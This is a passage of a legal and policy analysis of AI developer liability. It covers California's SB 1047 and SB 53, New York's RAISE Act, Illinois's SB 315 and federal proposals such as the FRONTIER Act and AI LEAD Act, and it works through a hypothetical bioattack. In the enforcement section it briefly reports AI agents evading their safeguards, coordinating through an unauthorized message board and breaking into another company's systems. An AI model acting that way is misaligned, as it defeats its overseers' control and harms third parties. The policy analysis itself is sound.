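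Reasonable assurance concerns how confident a developer can be in the result, whereas reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. Financial auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. Suppose a developer runs every known test for biological misuse and finds nothing, but its scientists admit that the tests could miss a danger. The developer has probably taken reasonable care, but it is much less clear that it can give reasonable assurance.

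Anthropic's larger objection was that the July version would have let the state sue for large penalties even if nobody had been hurt. Developers would also have had to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that a state agency without experience building frontier models might require the wrong things. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

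The company wanted the state to rely mainly on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what it contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to produce, publish or carry out its plan, if it lied about the plan, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm.

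Anthropic had a commercial interest in lighter enforcement, but its point about uncertainty was reasonable. Its proposal is weakest for the worst catastrophes, because a developer can't pay more than it has, and the letter did not address that problem. Deterrence also works badly if executives sincerely believe that a catastrophe won't happen. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that skeptics could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

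Wiener accepted many of the requests. The enrolled text sets a "reasonable care" standard and makes the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer met it. The amendments also removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and a section on uniform pricing. Anthropic had also wanted a 15-day deadline for incident reports and the removal of the catch-all harm clause, but it got neither. The bill still required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

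Writing again in August, Anthropic (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had substantially narrowed enforcement before harm occurred. It was still concerned about the auditors, who would have had to check compliance with the whole section, including the duty of reasonable care, under binding rules from the Government Operations Agency. They might therefore have faced the unusually difficult legal task of deciding what reasonable care meant before any court had done so. Anthropic did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement.

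### What the bill added to negligence law

Anthropic's July letter described the bill as mostly strengthening and clarifying existing tort law. That is fair for the central duty, which negligence law already imposes. The bill listed four considerations for judging a developer's care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. These were "relevant but not conclusive", which is also how courts treat industry custom.

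The bill would still have established that developers had a duty of care, at least in a suit by the attorney general. A developer couldn't have argued, as it might in an ordinary negligence case, that public policy exempts makers of general-purpose technology from that duty.

The attorney general could also have acted without an injured plaintiff. But to collect the percentage penalty for harm that had already occurred, the state would still have had to show that the violation caused the harm.

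The requirements to publish and keep records would also have helped victims. In the airport attack described earlier, the families would have had a published protocol and an audit report before they filed suit, and the developer would have had to keep its test results for at least five years. The duty to make a model's actions traceable might have produced evidence that the attacker had used the model.

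Only the attorney general could sue for penalties under the bill, but private plaintiffs could still sue for negligence. California's Evidence Code also lets a plaintiff establish a presumption of carelessness by showing that the defendant violated a safety statute and that the violation caused the kind of injury the legislature wanted to prevent. This presumption wouldn't have helped much with the bill's general duty of care, since a plaintiff who proves a lack of reasonable care has already proved negligence. It could have helped considerably if a developer had no shutdown capability or had skipped the assessment before release.

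The bill did little about the limits on compensation. It did not require insurance or extend private negligence claims to businesses that had lost only income.

### Vagueness, open weights and small firms

Opponents of the bill included investors, business groups and some Democrats in Congress. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would create arbitrary obstacles and hinder investment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the bill premature in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the August amendments with adding flexibility and clarity, but still found substantial problems with the bill's structure. They and others also thought the subject should be left to Congress.

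When critics called the standard of reasonable care vague, Wiener replied that courts have applied it for centuries. He was right, but they have mostly applied it to dangers that people understand better than this one. Drivers know roughly what a jury expects of them, whereas no jury has ever decided how many weeks a developer should spend testing a model for biological misuse. Vetoing the bill didn't remove that uncertainty, because developers can face the same question in any negligence suit. The complaint was stronger against the bill's release ban, which had no clear equivalent in existing law and depended on an "unreasonable risk" that nobody could calculate.

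The dispute over open weights was harder to resolve. Critics feared that the bill would make developers responsible for anything other people did with downloaded models, and that developers would stop publishing their models.

The sponsors addressed part of this objection in the bill's text. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning became the responsible developer of the new model. But the original developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications before releasing the weights. If someone could cheaply remove a model's safeguards and use it to make a weapon, the developer would have had to consider that when deciding whether the risk was unreasonable. The bill would therefore have placed a heavier burden on open release for the most dangerous models. That seems justified, because the danger to the public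 is greater when nobody can withdraw the model.

SB 1047 was poorly drafted on modified copies of a model. Copies of a covered model generally counted as "derivatives", for which the original developer had duties, but the definition included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy whose safeguards somebody had removed for a few thousand dollars, which was the case that worried both sides most. A court might have treated such a copy as the covered model itself, and the testing duty covered modifications of any cost, but neither a developer nor a victim could have been sure how the law applied.

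The objection about small firms was the weakest. The sponsors pointed to the $100 million threshold, which few startups could reach. A small company that built a product on another developer's model had no duties under the bill unless it did very expensive fine-tuning. It might have suffered indirectly if large developers published fewer models for it to use, but that is the same as the argument about open weights.

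### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate's vote met that threshold, but the Assembly's fell six short. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, and the legislature did not override the veto.

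In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems could do.

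Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach to regulation might be warranted if Congress did nothing. He did not mention open weights or object to a duty of care as such.

Newsom's reasons for the veto are not very persuasive. Smaller models may well become dangerous, but that is a reason to add them to the bill. His complaint about basic functions makes more sense for a narrow program than for a general-purpose model, since the same weights that summarize an email can answer a question about a pathogen. Wiener responded that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

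### SB 53 and the turn to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop what he called workable guardrails. Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025.

The new law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments, and they must not make materially false statements about those risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It has no general duty of care, bar on releases, shutdown requirement or mandatory audit.

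Like Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, SB 53 lets companies decide what their plans contain and has the state enforce publication, honesty and compliance with the plan. The 15-day deadline is also the same. SB 53 leaves out the other half of the proposal, which would have made a developer liable if its inadequate plan contributed to a catastrophe. Victims have to rely on ordinary negligence law instead.

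SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can seek it. The law is much weaker than SB 1047 against a careless developer, but somewhat more practical against a secretive one because it allows fines for breaches that have harmed nobody, such as failing to publish a framework. SB 1047's percentage penalties required harm or an imminent threat.

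### New York's release ban and its replacement

New York's legislature tried to keep a release bar in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed on June 12, 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, describes thresholds of more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute, much like SB 1047's. The act also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if that cost the developer more than $5 million.

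This version of the RAISE Act would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) explained. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025).

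Governor Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating amendments with the legislature. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Legislature, 2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with a text close to SB 53. It also removed the release ban and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The final act omits the audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

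The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law. Hochul signed the amendments eight days later. Taken literally, those dates mean that New York had a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models for about a week. The amendments moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

New York kept some provisions that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and add reporting requirements, and large developers will pay for the office. They must also file a statement with it before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Privately held developers must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours.

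New York's legislature wrote in its findings that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no operative section of the law imposes a duty of care.

### Illinois adds independent audits

Illinois went further by bringing back the audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires this. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and that it passed the Illinois House unanimously, while five senators opposed it.

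The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

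These are useful protections, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. More importantly, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the act's disclosure rules and its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could follow it exactly and pass. SB 1047 would also have required the auditor to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Illinois avoided the legal difficulty that had worried Anthropic in 2024, but in doing so it gave up an outside judgment on whether the precautions were good enough.

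The three enacted laws define a frontier model and a large developer almost identically. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws have effectively created a national compliance standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states anyway. The table compares the three laws with the two stricter texts.

| Law | Main duties | Threshold | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | In force |
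|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Reasonable care, release bar, safety protocol, shutdown capability, annual audit, 72-hour incident reports | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute | 10% of compute cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Attorney general | Never (vetoed) |
| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a framework, model reports, 15-day incident reports | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | January 1, 2026 |
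| RAISE, New York, June 2025 text | Safety protocol, release bar, incident reports | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute, or distillation above $5 million | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE, New York, as amended | Publish and follow a framework, model reports, 72-hour incident reports, ownership statement | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for ownership statements | January 1, 2027 |
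| SB 315, Illinois | Same as amended RAISE, plus annual audit and whistleblower protections | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general; state emergency agency for ownership statements | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

### How a published plan can become evidence

The plans that these laws make developers publish can help a jury decide what reasonable care was, even though the laws don't require such care. California courts have long let juries consider a defendant's own safety rules as evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the state's supreme court held that the police department's safety bulletins were admissible. Such rules aren't conclusive, because a cautious company may promise more than the law requires.

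Suppose the developer in the airport case had published a framework promising six weeks of biological testing, but released the model after two. Under SB 53, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million from the developer for not following its framework. The families could use the same document in their negligence suit to show that the developer had foreseen biological misuse and had thought six weeks of testing worth doing. They would still have to prove that the missing four weeks made a difference.

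If the developer had promised only two weeks, the families could compare its framework with its competitors'. If four of them promised six weeks, the developer would have to explain why two were enough. SB 1047 would have written this comparison into the statute, but a jury can already make it in an ordinary case. The disclosure laws make it easier by making the frameworks public.

Developers know this, so they have a reason to write vague plans. A promise to conduct "appropriate testing" is hard to break or to compare with anything. The state laws partly counter this by listing the subjects that a framework must cover. New York also requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", words that Illinois left out. Both states require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, so a company that weakens its promises will leave a record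 of when and why.

New York and Illinois do not let private individuals sue for violations of their acts. But both acts preserve duties and remedies under other laws, according to the texts from the New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so people can still sue for negligence. Neither act has a safe harbor that treats a developer as careful because it complied. New York's act expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, as a developer would argue about the airport attacker.

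### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty or lawsuit under SB 53, which has been in force for less than a year. The attorneys general of New York and Illinois can't enforce their states' laws until January 2027. It is too early to know whether officials will challenge a developer whose framework is weak or only one that has no framework.

A July 2026 incident suggests that the reporting rules may miss important warnings. OpenAI agents got around their safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorized message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the state laws, most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior,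 in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI might have been able to argue that the break-in did not qualify. The break-in fits SB 1047's definition better, because that definition covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured.

The legislators who sponsored the three laws don't think legislation will move fast enough. On September 3, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for frontier developers to negotiate an agreement among themselves to slow down until safety research catches up, with outside verification. The agreement would be voluntary, and the legislators presented it as an addition to state and federal law.

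## Federal bills that would impose a duty of care or limit liability

California, New York and Illinois make developers publish safety plans, but their laws don't give courts a standard for how careful a developer has to be. Some members of Congress want federal law to set one. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has drafted a duty of care for AI developers, and Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed treating AI systems as products that people can sue over. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on inspections by licensed private bodies. Other bills would reduce developers' liability, usually in return for publishing information or passing an inspection.

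### Blackburn's duty to users

On March 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes it as a collection of proposals from both parties on AI and the internet. Title I contains the duty of care, which would require AI developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

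Title I would protect only "users", which is a serious limit because ordinary negligence law protects everyone whom a company foreseeably endangers. In the airport attack described earlier, the attacker was the only user, so Title I would not cover the two thousand people he killed.

Accounts differ on which developers would owe the duty. The press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) refer to AI developers in general. But Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) applies the draft's words "reasonable care in the design, development, and operation" to chatbots. Digital Policy Alert's *Senator released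 draft of TRUMP AMERICA AI Act including design requirement* (2026) also limits the duty to chatbots.

The narrower reading is more likely to be right, because it comes from the accounts that describe Title I most closely. Manatt's broader description fits Title VII, which has a separate negligence rule for all AI systems. The leading frontier developers all run chatbots, so they would owe the Title I duty for those products under either reading. It is less clear whether they would owe it for a model that other companies build into their own software.

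Under the draft, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write minimum safeguards for chatbots. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft treats a breach of the duty as an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC could therefore act without waiting for an injured person to sue.

Blackburn's first outline of the bill, which her office published in December 2025, gives a clearer picture of the harms she had in mind. It would have required companies to assess how their algorithms and "engagement mechanics" contribute to psychological, physical, financial and exploitative harm. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* argues for such a duty in similar terms, citing chatbots that simulate emotional relationships with children. These harms are real, but a safeguard against manipulative chatbots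 may do nothing to stop someone from growing a pathogen.

The December outline had a separate section on catastrophic risk. It would have required large frontier developers to write and follow protocols for managing that risk, publish reports on their models, and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The March summary has no such section, but it keeps a federal program that would evaluate advanced systems before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that don't take part.

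No one had formally introduced Blackburn's draft by late March, and Manatt thought it unlikely to advance in its current form. Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called it a "mood board" of grievances with large technology companies in *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*. Title VII may have the best prospects because it is taken from a bill that already has a sponsor from each party.

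### Suing over AI as a defective product

Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In their joint announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley), Durbin argued that the threat of lawsuits would force companies to build their products "with safety in mind". Like Blackburn, the sponsors were mainly worried about chatbots and teenagers. But the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and it doesn't require the injured person to have been a user.

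The bill would make a developer liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care in designing a system or in warning about its risks. A developer would also be liable if the system didn't match an express promise about it, or if the system was defective and "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Under this last rule, the developer would be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it took all possible care.

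The families in the airport case could sue under the bill's negligence rule for design. The bill defines "design" to include testing, so a developer that cut its biological tests short might have failed to take reasonable care. The families would also have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* says the bill puts this burden on developers, but the bill's text puts it on the person suing.

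The strict-liability rule would spare the families from having to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove a defect, and the bill has no test for when a model is defective. No model can resist every jailbreak, so a court is unlikely to treat every successful one as proof of a defect. It would probably ask whether the remaining danger was unreasonable given the model's benefits, which is close to the question in a negligence case.

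Under the AI LEAD Act, a product must be defective, as well as cause harm, for strict liability to apply. This weakens one of the main objections to strict liability. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, raised that objection to an Illinois chatbot bill, arguing that liability should match "actual wrongdoing, not mere causation".

The reference to foreseeable misuse would help the families more. A developer would find it hard to argue that it was not responsible for the attacker's crime if its own reports had predicted such crimes. But the families would still have to show that the defect caused the deaths, which is likely to be as hard as in a negligence case. The bill lets a court infer a defect from an incident "of a kind that ordinarily occurs" because of one, but biological attacks are not of that kind.

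Developers that release their models' weights would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", meaning one that changes the system's purpose or use and that the developer neither authorized nor could reasonably have anticipated. People remove the safeguards from downloaded models so often that a developer would struggle to argue that it could not have anticipated this.

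The bill also covers purely financial losses, which negligence law usually does not. A shopkeeper who lost income when the airport closed might therefore have a claim. But the bill lets "an individual" or a class of individuals sue and doesn't mention companies, even though its headings refer to harm to businesses. If courts took that wording literally, companies couldn't sue, so most of the airport's shops would still have no claim.

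State attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue too. The US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, though the bill gives no amount. Developers couldn't use their terms of service to waive or unreasonably limit liability. The act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this could raise due process concerns. Retroactive liability can compensate people who have already been hurt, but it can't change how developers acted before the law passed.

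Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, doubts that the bill is necessary, because existing product liability law may already cover harm from AI. No appeals court has resolved whether it does, but Congress could do so in one sentence. Like negligence law, the bill is weak in a catastrophe, because a developer can't pay for a trillion dollars of damage and the bill doesn't require insurance.

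### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and safety frameworks

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is aimed specifically at catastrophic risk and would apply before anyone was hurt. It would divide developers into three tiers, and developers in a higher tier would also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model by the time of release; incident reports within 72 hours |
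| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework, an annual audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization |

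A company must pass both financial thresholds to move up to the level that requires independent verification. One that had spent $30 billion on AI but earned $4 billion would be exempt, however dangerous its models were.

The central duty on large developers is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the weights from theft. It must also cover outside testing, incident response and internal controls.

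So far this is close to SB 53. The main difference is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The bill leaves open how specific those requirements would be. Specific ones would prevent a developer from satisfying the law with a promise of "appropriate testing", but ones that merely repeated the act's list of topics would not.

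Penalties would be higher than under the state laws. A developer that broke its own framework could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. The US Attorney General could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports. The bill would not give injured people a new right to sue a developer, but it would not protect developers from ordinary negligence suits either.

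It also contains no general duty of care. A large developer must follow its framework, and the framework must meet the Under Secretary's minimum, but no provision requires the developer to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.

### Audits and independent verification

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year. As in Illinois, the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework and could not accept a fee that depended on the result. The auditor would also examine the company's internal controls, but would not decide whether the framework was good enough.

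For very large developers, an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license, would make that decision. To get a license, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it would use. The developer would have to give its IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The IVO would cover both released models and those used only inside the company.

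At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold unfavorable findings. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO later learned something that overturned its findings, it would have to issue a new report within seven days.

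This is a much more serious inspection than any state law requires, but it has weaknesses. The developer would choose its own IVO and would prefer a lenient one. The bill bars auditors' fees from depending on their findings but has no such rule for IVOs, leaving their conflicts of interest to regulation. The assessment duty also wouldn't begin until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first IVO with room for a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified.

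One provision would discourage IVOs from being lenient. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. IVOs would therefore have a reason to put their doubts in writing.

### Benefits that outweigh the risk

Under the bill, the benchmark for IVOs' assessments is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*. A developer meets this benchmark if its precautions are "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

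An IVO would compare the model's total benefit with its total catastrophic risk. This resembles the Hand test for negligence, but under that test a court compares the burden of a particular precaution with the harm it would prevent. The IVO's comparison would not include the burden of a missing precaution.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A filter costing $40 million a year would halve the chance and so reduce the expected loss by $500 million a year. Under the Hand test, a developer that left it out would be negligent, however useful the model was. The table applies both standards to three models with the same risk but different benefits. All the numbers are invented.

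| Expected benefits per year | Benchmark without the filter | Benchmark with the filter | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Met | Met | Careless to omit the filter |
| $700 million | Not met | Met | Careless to omit the filter |
| $300 million | Not met | Not met | Careless to release the model at all |

The filter would prevent the same amount of harm in each case, but only the $700 million model needs it to meet the benchmark. The $50 billion model meets the benchmark without the filter, which leaves the public with an extra $500 million in expected losses every year. It would keep meeting the benchmark until its yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe reached 1 in 20.

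Negligence law can also take a model's total benefits into account. In the last row, withholding the model would sacrifice $300 million in benefits to avoid $500 million in expected harm, so releasing it would be careless even with the filter. But if a court found a model worth releasing, it would then ask whether the developer had left out a cheap safeguard. An IVO applying the benchmark would not need to ask this, because the bill directs it to recommend only the corrective actions "necessary to achieve" acceptable mitigation.

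The benchmark might work better in practice for two reasons. The framework has to incorporate widely accepted best practices, so once most companies used the filter, the Under Secretary could expect the framework to include it. The word "ensure" could also make the test stricter. Suppose experts' estimates of the yearly risk for the $50 billion model ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. At the highest estimate, the expected loss is $100 billion. An IVO could reasonably conclude that the precautions did not meet the "ensure" standard, even if most of the experts thought the benefits outweighed the risk.

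The definition of risk has the opposite effect, because it leaves out smaller incidents. If a model repeatedly helped attackers kill 30 people at a time, those deaths might not count toward its risk, while every dollar it saved an office worker could count as a benefit. The bill also doesn't say who has to anticipate the benefits. The developer will have the most detailed forecasts and the strongest reason to make them optimistic.

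Congress could fix the main problem by keeping the comparison of total benefits and risks and adding a requirement that developers take every precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. An IVO would find the probabilities as hard to estimate as a jury would, but it would at least look for missing safeguards.

### Falling short of the benchmark

Missing the benchmark is not itself a violation of the FRONTIER Act, because none of the provisions that carry fines requires a developer to reach an acceptable level of mitigation. The House bill text lists the section 5 violations for which a very large developer can be fined, which include failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, and failing to file or publish reports. A developer can also be fined for a material misrepresentation in the report it sends the Under Secretary after an assessment.

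A developer could therefore receive a report that its biological safeguards were inadequate, answer on time that it planned only minor changes, and publish the IVO's unfavorable opinion without owing anything. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but the section does not expressly authorize her to make the company adopt the IVO's recommendations.

If the IVO concludes that the shortfall poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can consider an emergency order. A serious danger that is not imminent would lead only to reports.

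The Under Secretary might be able to close part of this gap by regulation. The bill requires her to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action", which suggests that some recommendations could become compulsory. But the list of penalties refers to subsections of the act, not to those rules, so a developer could argue that breaking the rules carries no fine.

Section 4 offers a firmer basis because it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the Under Secretary decides what frameworks must contain at a minimum. If she required each company to promise in its framework that it would meet the benchmark, breaking that promise would violate section 4 and could cost the company $1 million a day. The bill neither requires nor clearly forbids such a rule, so a company would probably challenge it in court.

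The list also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in to receiving reports, which imposes no duty on developers, but omits the next subsection, which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, a company that destroyed those records might escape the fine.

An unfavorable assessment would matter even without penalties. Investors, insurers and customers could read the published version, and families suing after an attack could use it to show that the developer knew its safeguards were inadequate. For a company that takes lawsuits seriously, this could be a stronger deterrent than the fines, but only if ordinary tort law remains available.

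### Near-immunity for the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs far more than developers. A licensed IVO would be immune from suits under federal and state law over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other countermeasures in public health emergencies, and that definition is very hard to meet.

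The families in the airport case could not sue an IVO for carelessly overlooking the missing tests. In any suit they could bring, they could not demand its internal documents until a judge had ruled on its motion to dismiss, so they would have to describe the misconduct convincingly before seeing the best evidence of it. Businesses that had lost property in a cyberattack could not recover damages from an IVO, even if it had lied about the model.

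Without some protection from liability, few organizations would agree to act as IVOs. An IVO might earn a few million dollars from an assessment and then face claims for billions, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Fear of lawsuits could also drive out the most careful specialists first, because they would understand the danger best.

But this protection goes too far. Clients pay an IVO, but its mistakes mostly harm the public. Lawsuits would give the public some influence over how carefully the IVO works. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a license, which may not deter an IVO that is about to leave the business. A cap on damages at several times the IVO's fees would keep claims affordable without excusing carelessness. There is also no good reason to protect deliberate lies about property risks.

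### Safe harbors for developers

A safe harbor protects a developer from some or all liability if the developer meets certain conditions. Bills differ mainly in the conditions they set.

Illinois's SB 3444, a separate bill from the SB 315 that became law, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company that published those reports but cut its biological tests short through ordinary carelessness could therefore escape liability for the airport attack. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known and serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

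Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed narrower protection from liability in the RISE Act of 2025. It would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes a mistake. In exchange, the developer would have to publish documents explaining how the model works and what its limits are. The protection would not cover a developer's reckless or willful misconduct, and the professional would remain responsible to the client. This protection makes some sense when a doctor can check a model's diagnosis, but it would not apply to the airport attacker, who was not serving a client.

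An early version of California's SB 813 set a more demanding condition. It would have given a developer a defense in injury suits if a private body approved by the state had certified its model. Legislators amended the bill before Newsom signed it, so the early version shows how such a defense could work but isn't a guide to California law. Supporters wanted the defense to attract developers to a voluntary inspection system. The FRONTIER Act doesn't need that incentive, because its inspections would be compulsory for the largest companies.

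The White House has proposed a limit on liability that would require nothing of developers in return. According to Latham & Watkins, its policy framework of March 20, 2026 recommends that states not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Almost all catastrophic misuse is unlawful conduct by a third party, so if "penalize" covers damages as well as fines, the recommendation could protect a developer that had ignored clear warnings of an attack. But the framework would also preserve states' generally applicable laws, which may include negligence law, so its effect would depend on how Congress drafted the legislation.

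### When compliance should excuse a developer

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care that a jury can still reject. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court could likewise consider compliance but would not have to accept it as a defense. A product that violated an applicable safety rule would count as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. Similarly, under the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act Model Bill* (2026), which covers children's chatbots, meeting industry standards would not prove that a company had taken due care.

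The best argument for going further is that uncertainty can make a company less careful. In Ramakrishnan's example from earlier, if the company is sure that a court would accept the advanced safety program as reasonable care, it chooses that program for $50 million over the basic one, whose total expected cost is $60 million.

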